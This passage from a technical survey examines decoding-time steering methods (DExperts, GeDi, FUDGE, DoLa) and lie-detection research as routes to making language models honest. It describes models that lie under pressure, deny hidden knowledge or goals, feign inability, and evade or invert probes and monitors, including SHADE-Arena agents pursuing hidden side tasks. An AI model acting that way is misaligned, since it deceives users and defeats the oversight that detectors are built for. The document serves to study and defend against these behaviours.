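| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
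| No | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Unsure | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

At α = 1, the products are 0.70 · 0.375 = 0.2625 for "yes", 0.20 · 6 = 1.2 for "no" and 0.10 · 1 = 0.1 for "unsure". Dividing each by their sum, 1.5625, gives the steered probabilities. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.77 nats at α = 1 and 1.46 nats at α = 2. At α = 2, the probability of "unsure" falls close to zero, although the expert and the anti-expert give it the same probability, because the product for "no" is so much larger. Strong steering can therefore make an honest admission of uncertainty much less likely.

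With the same numbers and ω = 1, GeDi in its simplest form gives 0.46 for "yes", 0.42 for "no" and 0.12 for "unsure", so "yes" is still the most likely word. The same exponent changes the probabilities more in DExperts because it multiplies them by a ratio that has no upper limit, while GeDi multiplies them by the probability that the text has the attribute, which is at most 1.

If the ratio has no limit, it can make an unsuitable rare token likely. Suppose an absurd word has a probability of one in a million under the base model, one in ten thousand under the expert and one in ten million under the anti-expert. The expert's probability is 1,000 times the anti-expert's, but estimates this small are unreliable. At α = 2, the word's weight becomes 0.000001 · 1,000² = 1, and it would get about 12% of the probability in the example above.

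DExperts prevents this by discarding unlikely tokens before it adds the experts' logits. In the experiments, it kept only the smallest set of tokens that together made up at least 90% of the base model's probability. The experts can change the ranking of these tokens but cannot bring back any others. This protects fluency because the base model might plausibly have written any of the remaining tokens next.

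The cut-off can prevent DExperts from making a model more honest, which the table doesn't show. "Yes" and "no" add up to 0.90, so DExperts would discard "unsure" before steering begins. If the base model gave "yes" a probability of 0.95, DExperts would keep only "yes", and no steering strength could change the answer. The method can therefore correct a model that splits its probability between a true and a false answer, but not one that puts nearly all of it on the false answer at the first word.

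### What the contrast achieved

Liu and colleagues tested detoxification on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They used each method to generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless openings, except that they tested PPLM on only 1,000 because it was so slow. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. The table gives the highest score among each opening's 25 continuations, averaged over openings, and the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more.

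| Method | Average maximum toxicity | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52% | 25 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 52% | 33 |
| Expert writing alone | 0.485 | 46% | 41 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36% | 31 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 22% | 60 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19% | 52 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 13% | 32 |

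DExperts reduced toxicity most, and its perplexity was about half that of GeDi. Part of the perplexity gap may come from how the methods discard tokens. DExperts discards those to which the base model assigns low probability, while GeDi discards those that its classifier scores low. At the recommended settings, which include ω = 30, GeDi can discard tokens holding up to 80% of the reweighted probability, even if those tokens would read naturally.

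The expert did little to reduce toxicity when it generated text alone, so most of the benefit comes from the contrast. In the version with only an anti-expert, the base model takes the expert's place and the logits become (1 + α)z − αz⁻. Toxicity was almost as low as with both, but the text was less fluent and less varied. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast. Their expert and anti-expert were both trained on online comments, so the style of those comments cancelled out. GPT-2 was trained on general web pages, so subtracting the anti-expert from it also penalised features unrelated to toxicity. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, raises the related problem that the subtracted model may have lost ordinary language skill as well as acquiring the unwanted behaviour, and the subtraction can't separate the two.

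Steering away from something also gives little guidance on what to write instead. Liu and colleagues collected openings that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25. Full DExperts continued them positively 36% of the time, but subtracting a negative anti-expert alone did so only 4% of the time. An anti-expert trained on lies might similarly make a model evasive rather than forthcoming.

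The experts can be small and need little training data. Experts with 124 million parameters lowered average maximum toxicity to 0.302, slightly further than large ones did, at a perplexity of 38. Training on about 650 toxic comments was enough to match GeDi. The experts also worked on GPT-3 Ada, which was available only through an interface that revealed the 100 most probable tokens. They cut its average maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293.

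This is harder to repeat for honesty, because what counts as a lie depends on the base model's beliefs, and a small expert has beliefs of its own. Suppose the base model would correctly answer that a drug is unsafe, but the expert, which has learned to answer honestly, wrongly believes the drug is safe. The expert would push the base model away from its honest answer and toward a statement the base model believes is false. Experts made from copies of the base model would avoid much of this problem, but would require running three large models instead of one.

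### When the steering is too strong

Liu and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between toxicity and fluency for α from 1.0 to 2.2, and a similar one for sentiment up to α = 3.4. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Air-Decoding* that fluency drops sharply when methods of this kind are pushed past a critical strength. They call this attribute collapse and trace it to how the methods treat ordinary words.

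The opening "The painting" might continue with "of". In their example, a positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" 0.03, while a negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05. Bayes' rule scores "good" at 0.1/0.11 = 0.91 and "of" at 0.03/0.08 = 0.375. A high exponent on these scores then makes "The painting good" more likely than "The painting of", although "of" is neutral in sentiment.

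Air-Decoding replaces each class model's probability P with −1/ln P before applying Bayes' rule. This keeps the words' ranking but narrows the differences between their scores, so "good" scores 0.67 and "of" 0.46. In sentiment tests on GPT-2 Medium, Air-Decoding produced the intended sentiment 97% of the time at a perplexity of 27. DExperts reached 95% at a perplexity of 52, GeDi 94% at 170 and PPLM 69% at 35.

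An honesty expert would have the same problem with words like "however" and "approximately". If they are more common in honest text, strong steering would insert them everywhere, and the model would sound careful without being more truthful.

### Why measurements of PPLM disagree

PPLM barely changed toxicity in Liu and colleagues' test, but Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (*RealToxicityPrompts*, 2020) had earlier found it one of the most effective methods they tried. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021) quote Gehman's figures and add a measurement on their own 1.4-billion-parameter model. All three teams used the same toxicity classifier and harmless openings from the same dataset.

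| Measured by | Average maximum toxicity, without and with PPLM | At least one toxic continuation, without and with PPLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gehman and colleagues | 0.51 → 0.32 | 48% → 17% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.527 → 0.520 | 52% → 52% |
| Welbl and colleagues | 0.47 → 0.37 | 44% → 25% |

One reason for the disagreement is that Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per opening from plain GPT-2 but only ten with PPLM, which took 14 seconds per continuation. The worst of ten continuations is usually milder than the worst of 25, even if steering does nothing. If every opening were equally risky, a 48% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would correspond to a 23% chance in ten. Real openings differ in risk, which makes the drop smaller, so plain GPT-2 would have scored between 23% and 48% with ten continuations. PPLM's 17% should be compared with a figure in that range,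 so some of its apparent benefit comes from drawing fewer samples.

PPLM also chose only among the ten most probable tokens at each step, while plain GPT-2 chose from a set covering 90% of the probability. That set is often much larger, and insults may be more common among its less probable tokens. Model size is less likely to explain the difference. PPLM ran on GPT-2 Medium and the baseline on GPT-2 Small, but a separate comparison found that the two models had nearly the same toxicity on these openings.

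Liu and colleagues sampled in the same way with and without PPLM, so their comparison is fairer. However, they may have used PPLM badly. They chose a step size of 0.20, ten times the one in the earlier test, after trying five values on twenty openings. Perplexity rose from 25 to 33, so PPLM was changing the text, but it didn't make the text less toxic. Steps that large may have overshot, as they did in the potato experiment, or the classifier that Liu and colleagues retrained for the larger model may have been poor.

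The third measurement suggests a moderate effect. The team that made it included Sumanth Dathathri, the first author of the PPLM paper, so they probably knew how to tune the method. But they tested a different model, so their result can't show which of the other two measurements is more accurate for GPT-2.

Honesty experiments can go wrong in the same way. The chance of catching at least one lie grows with the number of samples, so a steered model with fewer samples per question than the unsteered model would look more honest even if the steering had no effect.

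### FUDGE: predicting how the text will turn out

PPLM's classifier evaluates the text one token ahead. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) instead trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute. To create the training data, Yang and Klein cut off labeled texts after every token and gave each fragment the label of the full text. At each generation step, FUDGE multiplies the probability of each of the base model's 200 most probable tokens by the classifier's estimate for the text with that token added.

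This lets FUDGE choose words that lead to the desired text later. When steering toward the topic of space, it wrote "mysterious ship" because the phrase led easily to "Earth", which was on the list of space words, although "ship" was not. In a test on rhyming couplets, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". FUDGE wrote "pretty" before "clear" so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable instead of the eighth.

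The couplet test used the opening lines of 154 Shakespeare couplets. A completion passed if it had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE passed 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned for the task and 0% for PPLM. PPLM's classifiers take GPT-2's last layer as input, while FUDGE's take the text itself. PPLM's classifiers were very poor at predicting metre and rhyme, and Yang and Klein suspect that this information is hard to extract from the last layer.

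In principle, GeDi's score also accounts to some extent for how a text will continue. If its two class models are trained on finished texts, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a fragment comes from a text of the wanted class. But GeDi divides each text's log-probability by its length to make generation more stable, so its score is no longer that probability.

Foresight matters most for omission. Mary's answer to her boyfriend, in the introduction, was misleading only because it left out her date with Valentino. An honest answer could begin with the same sentence and then mention the date, so a classifier that judges only the words so far can't tell the two answers apart after that sentence.

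FUDGE could distinguish the two at the point where the answer either stops or goes on. Suppose a model in Mary's position would stop there with a probability of 0.9 and continue with "but" with a probability of 0.1. Suppose the classifier estimates the chance of a full disclosure at 0.05 if the model stops, since it might still add another sentence, and at 0.6 if it writes "but". Multiplying and rescaling gives 0.43 for stopping and 0.57 for "but", so FUDGE would have made disclosure much more likely even though there was no false statement to detect.

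The classifier is the difficult part because, to estimate the chance of disclosure, it needs the information that there was a date and that the boyfriend would want to hear about it. Researchers could supply this information in experiments where the prompt contains the hidden fact, as in Luikham's scenarios. In ordinary use, it would have to come from the model.

### Subtracting a less truthful model

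Wang and colleagues class DExperts as a form of contrastive decoding, a family of methods that compare two sets of predictions and favour the tokens on which the better set is ahead. Researchers soon applied the idea to factual errors. Induce-then-contrast decoding, as *DHI* (2026) describes it, starts by making a model less truthful, usually by fine-tuning it on false information or by prompting it to make things up. It then subtracts this model's predictions from those of the original. *HICD* (2025) induces the errors by scattering the model's attention over the text, and DHI trains the error-prone model with a modified objective on true information. HICD's formula,

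p_steered ∝ exp[(1 + α) log p − α log p⁻]

is the same as that of DExperts with only an anti-expert.

DoLa, by Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), needs no second model. It compares the final layer's predictions with what the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. Suppose the model has to name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, perhaps because it fits the sentence, while the probability of "Olympia", the correct answer, grows in the later layers. Dividing the final probabilities by the early ones therefore favours "Olympia". For each token, DoLa picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. It discards tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, for the same reason DExperts has a cut-off.

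Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA with LLaMA, a family of open-weight models from 2023. DoLa raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of true answers from 30.4% to 42.1%. For the larger models, they also tried ordinary contrastive decoding, which subtracted the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions from the larger model's.

| Model and method | True | Informative | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
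| LLaMA-33B | 62.5% | 69.0% | 38.1% |
| LLaMA-33B minus LLaMA-7B | 81.5% | 45.0% | 62.7% |
| LLaMA-33B with DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2% | 84.5% | 19.1% |
| LLaMA-65B minus LLaMA-7B | 75.0% | 57.9% | 44.6% |
| LLaMA-65B with DoLa | 54.3% | 94.7% | 4.8% |

Subtracting the small model greatly raised the large one's share of true answers on TruthfulQA, but refusals could account for the whole gain. The benchmark counts refusals as true, and in both models they rose by more than the share of true answers did. DoLa, by contrast, made the 33-billion-parameter model refuse far less often. This lowered its score for truth but was still an improvement, because the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%.

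Later work casts doubt on the explanation for why these methods help. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the early-layer predictions DoLa uses tend to be flat, with similar scores for many tokens. Dividing by a completely flat distribution changes nothing, so when these predictions are nearly flat, DoLa is close to ordinary decoding with a cut-off. PruneCD instead gets its weaker predictions from the same model with some layers removed.

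*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tested contrastive decoding on models that take both images and text. It concluded that the method does not make them less likely to describe objects absent from the image. The higher benchmark scores came from a change in decoding behaviour. The paper recommends comparing every such method with greedy decoding and with a contrast containing no meaningful information. Text-only models may behave differently, but the gains reported for them need the same controls.

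### Errors and lies

These methods target errors, and there are reasons to expect them to work less well on lies. DoLa amplifies predictions that grow stronger from layer to layer, regardless of the cause. Huang points out that this growth can come from retrieving a fact, following an instruction or becoming more confident in a mistake.

Suppose a prompt pushes a model to answer "yes" when it represents "no" as the true answer. Its early layers give "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.4, and its later layers change these to 0.2 and 0.8. DoLa divides the final probabilities by the early ones, which gives 0.33 for "no" and 2 for "yes". Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.14 and 0.86, so DoLa would raise the probability of the lie from 0.8 to 0.86. Whether this happens in practice depends on where in the network the lie becomes the more likely answer, which may vary between models and prompts.

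Subtracting an error-prone copy of the model has a different weakness. It relies on the original being more truthful than the copy. If both give "yes" a probability of 0.8 under pressure, the formula returns 0.8 at every steering strength, so the method can't correct the original when it behaves as badly as the copy. DExperts could still shift the probability if its expert had learned to stay honest under the same pressure.

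*Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to dishonesty. It studies false answers that a model gives because the prompt pushes it toward them, and uses contrastive decoding to reduce them. The test adds misleading prompts to two sentiment datasets and one fact-checking dataset. A false answer is a lie only if the model still believes otherwise, so measuring lies would also require asking the model separately what it believes, as MASK does.

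The same model could also supply both sides of the contrast, once with a neutral prompt and once with the pressure prompt:

p_steered = softmax(z_pressure + α(z_neutral − z_pressure))

Both sets of predictions would then draw on the same knowledge, which avoids the problem of an expert with different beliefs. But at α = 1 the pressure terms cancel and only z_neutral remains, so the model answers as it would without the pressure prompt. This also removes any legitimate instructions and facts the prompt contained.

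## Liars' Bench: can a lie detector serve as the guiding classifier?

PPLM, GeDi and FUDGE all steer with an attribute classifier, so they depend on how well it estimates p(a|x). To steer toward honesty, they would need a lie detector as the classifier. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether lie detectors work on more than one kind of lie. It contains 72,863 honest and dishonest replies written by four open-weight models. As in MASK, a reply is a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it is under no pressure.

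### Seven datasets

The table describes the seven datasets, with figures for Llama-3.3-70B from *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows the AUROC of the benchmark's standard probe. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | What the model lies about | Lies | AUROC |
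| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed deception | Whether a statement is true, on orders from the system prompt | 3,045 of 5,432 | 0.95 |
| Convincing game | Itself, for example by claiming to be human | 167 of 267 | 1.00 |
| Insider trading | Its conduct in a simulated stock trade | 423 of 1,080 | 0.93 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context | 134 of 2,134 | 0.41 |
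| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 139 of 2,139 | 0.12 |
| Gender-Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender, which fine-tuning taught it | n/a | 0.45 |
| Soft-Trigger | Questions it can answer, when the prompt contains a trigger | n/a | n/a |

According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a wrong answer in instructed deception is labeled a lie only if the model otherwise gets the same statement right.

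The standard probe was trained on pairs of identical statements, one produced under an instruction to be honest and the other under an instruction to deceive. It does well on the three datasets where the prompt encourages lying. It does worse than chance on the two harm-pressure datasets, where the prompt contains no request to lie. An AUROC of 0.12 means it gives an honest reply a higher deception score than a lie 88% of the time.

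A detector that flags lies also needs a threshold. Liars' Bench sets it so that the detector flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. At that threshold, probes of this kind are near chance on most of the datasets, even where they rank replies well. Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe on Llama's middle layer instead of layer 20. Its AUROC on the knowledge reports rose from 0.11 to 0.94, but it still flagged none of the 139 lies. Reranking could use such a probe because it only compares scores, but a method that steers only when the score crosses the threshold could not.

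### When a lie and an honest reply are the same sentence

The knowledge reports are the hardest dataset and the most informative for steering. Each prompt contains a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject and asks the model to say only whether it knows the answer. The researchers separately test whether it knows the answer.

Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer. So do 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flags every denial therefore has an AUROC of

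½ · (1 + 125/139 − 135/2000) = 0.916

without any information about what the model knows. This rule looks like a good lie detector, but more than half the replies it flags are honest.

In one slice of the data, 78 lies and 112 honest replies are the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." A classifier that reads only the reply has to give all 190 the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. A larger classifier or more training data would not help, because the lies and honest replies differ only in b, the model's belief.

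Suppose we steered with such a classifier anyway. Among Llama's replies, 52% of denials are honest (135 of 260), as are 99% of the rest (1,865 of 1,879). Say the model can answer one question and can't answer another, but denies knowing the answer with a probability of 0.9 in both cases. With a steering strength of 5, we multiply each probability by the fifth power of the classifier's estimate and rescale, which gives 0.26 for a denial and 0.74 for a claim to know. On the first question, the model is now honest 74% of the time, up from 10%. On the second, it used to be honest 90% of the time and now makes a false claim 74% of the time. Any steering strength that makes the model more honest on the first question makes it less honest on the second.

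A classifier that also reads the question can do better, because some questions are easier than others. The research group EleutherAI tested this with Gemma 3 27B. They picked 60 trivia questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time, then attached the same "I don't know" reply to all of them, so the reply was a lie only for the first 60. Three language models acting as judges told the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, seemingly by using their own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's. Whether a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer a question predicted whether the reply was a lie with an AUROC of about 0.82. This works for trivia because models learn from much the same text. The judges did no better than chance when the denial concerned the model itself and there was no outside fact to check.

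A probe could add evidence about the particular model. While reading a question, a model may represent whether it knows the answer, and traces of this may remain in its activations as it writes the denial. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that on Mistral's knowledge reports, probes trained on other data had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.42, while one trained on the dataset itself reached 0.94 to 0.95. The higher scores show that the activations separate lies from honest replies, but the separation may not depend on what the model knows. On Llama, spotting denials is enough to achieve most of that separation.

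### Persona directions and the knowledge direction

Al Zami and colleagues tried two ways of reading honesty from a model's activations without training on labelled lies. The first, from earlier work by Mahadik and Skapars, has the model play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. The difference between the average activations for the two groups gives a persona direction, computed just as a steering vector is. A reply's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

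The original persona direction had an AUROC of only 0.593 on Llama's knowledge reports. Its deceptive roles controlled what they disclosed, but none pretended to be ignorant. When Al Zami and colleagues added four roles that deny knowledge they have, including a "feigned novice", and six honest counterparts, the AUROC rose to 0.912. But the improvement came from the wording of the denials, since a direction built from the new roles alone flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials, and almost none of the honest claims to know.

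The second method targets knowledge. An AI model wrote 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 about private, unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. The researchers inserted the same denial as the model's reply to every question. They subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones. Because the replies are identical, the resulting knowledge direction cannot simply detect a denial.

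The table compares the methods on lies and honest denials with the same wording. Al Zami and colleagues also scored 1,000 random directions, and the third column gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of them exceeded. This threshold is well above 0.5, probably because the lies and the honest denials follow different questions, and the questions also affect the activations.

| Model | Lies and honest denials | Random directions | Extended persona direction | Knowledge direction | Ordinary probe |
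| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 78 and 112 | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| Mistral | 494 and 729 | 0.755 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.766 |
| Qwen | 435 and 128 | 0.584 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.543 |
| Gemma (same opening sentence) | 34 and 85 | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.481 |

The knowledge direction beats the random directions on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. The Gemma data contain too few lies to compare them. The extended persona direction is no better than good random directions, although the original persona direction did somewhat better on Mistral, at 0.784.

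This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the direction tracks what the model knows. On Llama, the 95% interval runs from 0.728 to 0.852, and an ordinary probe trained on instructed lies does about as well. The answerable and unanswerable questions may also differ in ways unrelated to the model's knowledge, since a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. The direction is also unreliable outside this dataset. On Gemma's instructed lies its AUROC is 0.277, which means it usually scores an honest reply as more suspicious than a lie.

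Al Zami and colleagues also set the cutoff separately for each dataset, so that a detector flagged 1% of that dataset's honest replies. For each model, the best of six detectors then caught 47% of lies on Llama, 43% on Gemma, 23% on Mistral and 3% on Qwen, averaged over datasets. If 20 of every 1,000 replies were lies, the best detector on Llama would flag about nine lies and ten honest replies. A method that steered every flagged reply would therefore steer about as many honest replies as lies.

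### New kinds of lie

A detector may need training on more kinds of lie. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings, including false statements by a company's spokesperson, deliberate mistakes at chess and agreement with users' errors. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about their own transcripts, training on half the kinds of lie and testing on the rest.

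Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but on new kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely above what the same models achieved with a prompt alone. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining datasets did not help. Detectors transferred between lies that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters also worked on deliberate mistakes at chess, since both involve feigned inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

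A detector's score can reverse direction. In work that *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites, reinforcement learning reduced a probe's average AUROC on unfamiliar data to 0.376, although nobody had trained the models against the probe. The paper's own experiments suggest that the information can survive such a reversal. At the final layer, probes fitted on a mix of compliant and deceptive contexts had an AUROC of 1.000, while probes fitted only on compliant contexts scored near zero. A score near zero means the probe separates the two classes almost perfectly but with the wrong sign, so using it to steer a model away from deception would push the model toward lying.

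### Uncertain labels

Some of these failures may come from flaws in the tests rather than in the detectors. Gender-Secret and Soft-Trigger use model organisms, models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour. A model that has learned to deny knowing the user's gender is lying only if it believes it knows, and it might instead have learned the denial as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they deny. The beliefs may still exist, but the uncertainty makes a detector's failure on these models hard to interpret.

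Cooney and colleagues tested for the hidden belief with tasks that depend on it indirectly. For example, a French translation of "I went to the bakery" has to reflect the speaker's gender. A model from Liars' Bench that had learned that its user was male treated the user as male in 49% of such tasks. They trained new models whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief, and the best of these used it 78% of the time.

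Even on these better-verified lies, most detectors did badly. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe trained on instructed lies | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

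A judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on lies the models were trained to tell, but Liars' Bench kept only examples where the reasoning revealed the belief. The probe on "Did you lie?" still scored 0.85 when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to keep the user's gender secret. So the training, not the subject, seems to have made the lie harder to detect.

Labels for prompted lies can be wrong too. When Cooney and colleagues used a model to check Llama's harm-pressure choices, the model's answer differed from the supposedly correct one in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. They suspect that about a third of the questions in the underlying bank have faulty answers. The knowledge reports draw on the same bank and may share the problem. Detection rates also depend on how the threshold is set. An earlier probe had reportedly caught 96%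 of lies in a role-playing test at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the figure fell to 73.2% after Cooney and colleagues corrected how the released code set the threshold.

### What steering with a detector would optimise

A method that optimises a detector's score also optimises whatever the detector confuses with honesty, much as toxicity classifiers led detoxified models to avoid harmless text in some dialects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests for such confusions with datasets in which truth and another property conflict. Each of the eight earlier probes it tested failed on at least one dataset.

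One property that a probe may track instead of truth is compliance with instructions. The prompt contains the problem 7 + 6 and an instruction to use square brackets. The two candidate answers are "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. A probe that tracks compliance scores "[11]" higher. Steering with this probe would make the model more obedient, and therefore more likely to lie when instructed to.

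A probe can also learn to recognise probable text instead of true text, because trained models usually assign higher probability to true answers than to false ones. To separate the two, the researchers showed the model worked examples in which a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer the likelier continuation. A probe that tracks likelihood would reinforce whatever the model was already going to write. In the DExperts example, multiplying each probability by itself and rescaling would raise the false "yes" from 0.70 to 0.91.

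A detector's score can also depend on the prompt instead of the reply. In many test sets, only the lies are told under pressure, so a detector that recognises nothing but pressure could have an AUROC of 1. It would still give no guidance for steering, which has to choose between replies to the same prompt. Suppose the detector's estimate of honesty is u · v, where u depends only on the prompt and v only on the reply. All candidate replies share the same u, so it cancels when their probabilities are rescaled, and only v affects the choice.

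von Klinski and colleagues ran a test that comes close to the choice that steering has to make. They had three models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and as an ordinary assistant. They then placed both the true and the false answer under the same character's prompt. Many probes failed, particularly in this version. However, a simple linear probe that they trained on elementary facts, including true answers that broke an instruction, passed all three confounder tests and separated true from false answers best. So better training data can remove at least some of these confusions.

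As the K-Steering results suggested, steering through activations may also improve a detector's reading without making the reply more honest. Al Zami and colleagues saw something like this with the knowledge direction. A high score on this direction is supposed to mean that a model is denying something it knows, yet Llama lied more when they lowered the score by subtracting the direction from its activations. Llama was answering questions from the knowledge reports without any pressure to lie, and its share of denials rose from 5% to 70%, even though it still gave the answers when asked for them directly. Subtracting random directions of the same size raised the share by at most 10 percentage points. Adding the knowledge direction had no useful effect. The researchers call the experiment only suggestive because it was small and relied on pattern matching to grade the replies.

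A good detector also does not necessarily give a good steering direction. On a held-out set of Llama's lies, the extended persona direction and an ordinary probe had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.977 and 0.971. Al Zami and colleagues then used both to steer Llama in 27 scenarios where it had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. Without steering, Llama disclosed the fact 48% of the time. Steering toward the honest personas raised this to 61%, an increase with a 95% interval of 0 to 26 points, while steering toward honesty along the probe's direction gave 50%. Luikham likewise found that success at detecting deception does not always bring success at controlling it.

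### Where detectors work well

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS*, using more data and a more complex probe. Their dataset contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 types, labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict a fact given earlier in the transcript, so the label doesn't depend on which model is being tested. Their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens.

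They tested the probe on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. Cooney and colleagues' probes had been ineffective in this setting, but this one separated the two models with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a 3% false-alarm rate. It reached 0.987 in SHADE-Arena, where AI agents pursue hidden side tasks while doing ordinary work, slightly better than the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions (0.977).

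Part of the method addresses the problem of reading the prompt. After the reply, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers, and subtract one probe score from the other. Anything the prompt adds equally to both scores cancels out. Like any detector of false statements, the probe would still miss Mary's answer.

Detectors that read text can also perform well when the lie concerns something they can check. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, prompted but not fine-tuned, identified lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, though some of those tests were easy because the transcript contained an explicit instruction to lie. In Cadenza Labs and NDIF's *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest for lie detectors, EleutherAI's team reached 0.926 on the validation data using only text. Its judge model answered each question itself,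 broke the suspect model's reply into claims and checked them. Adding signals from inside the suspect model raised the score only to 0.945. The team later tested five linear probes on a wider range of data, and each ranked lies below honest replies on at least one dataset. Results were lower on the contest's hidden test data. On the eight datasets that Al Zami and colleagues could read, the best entry using model internals averaged 0.868.

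A judge that checks facts has the same drawback as a small expert in DExperts, because it would steer the model toward the judge's beliefs instead of the model's own. The probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues avoids this because it uses the model's own activations, but they used it to monitor models, not to steer them. Strong optimisation could still find deceptive replies that the probe misses, and *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* reports that training with a detector can lead to either honesty or evasion. The probe's follow-up question also makes sense only after a complete reply, so the probe is better suited to choosing among finished replies than to steering each token.

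## Reranking and training with a lie detector: what the KL penalty does

If a lie detector needs complete replies, researchers can sample several and keep the one it scores as most honest, or they can train the model to write replies that score well. Either way, the result depends heavily on how often the base model is honest.

### The best distribution under a KL penalty

Let r(x) be the score of a reply x, for instance 1 if a detector judges it honest and 0 if not. Training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution q that maximises

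J(q) = Σ q(x) · r(x) − λ · KL(q‖p)

where p is the base model and λ, the KL coefficient, sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty is necessary. Without it, the best q puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, so the model would collapse into repeating that text even if the scores were perfect.

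To find the best q with the penalty, we can write out the KL divergence and merge the two sums:

J(q) = −λ · Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / (p(x) · e^(r(x)/λ)) )

The product p(x) · e^(r(x)/λ) does not sum to 1 over all texts. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution, p*, and the objective becomes

J(q) = λ · ln Z − λ · KL(q‖p*)

Only the last term depends on q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best q is p* itself:

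p*(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(r(x)/λ)

If the score is ln p(a|x), this becomes p(x) · p(a|x)^(1/λ), the steering formula from the introduction, so training with a KL penalty and steering during generation can have the same target distribution. Korbak and colleagues describe PPLM as one way to sample from such a target without changing the model's weights, while training is meant to change the weights so that the model produces that distribution itself.

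When the score is 0 or 1, the formula means that the log-odds of a good output rise by 1/λ on every prompt, as *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper on image generators, points out. With λ = 0.5, the odds of an honest answer increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A model that answered honestly 10% of the time would now do so 45% of the time, but one that started at 1% would reach only 7%. An answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero.

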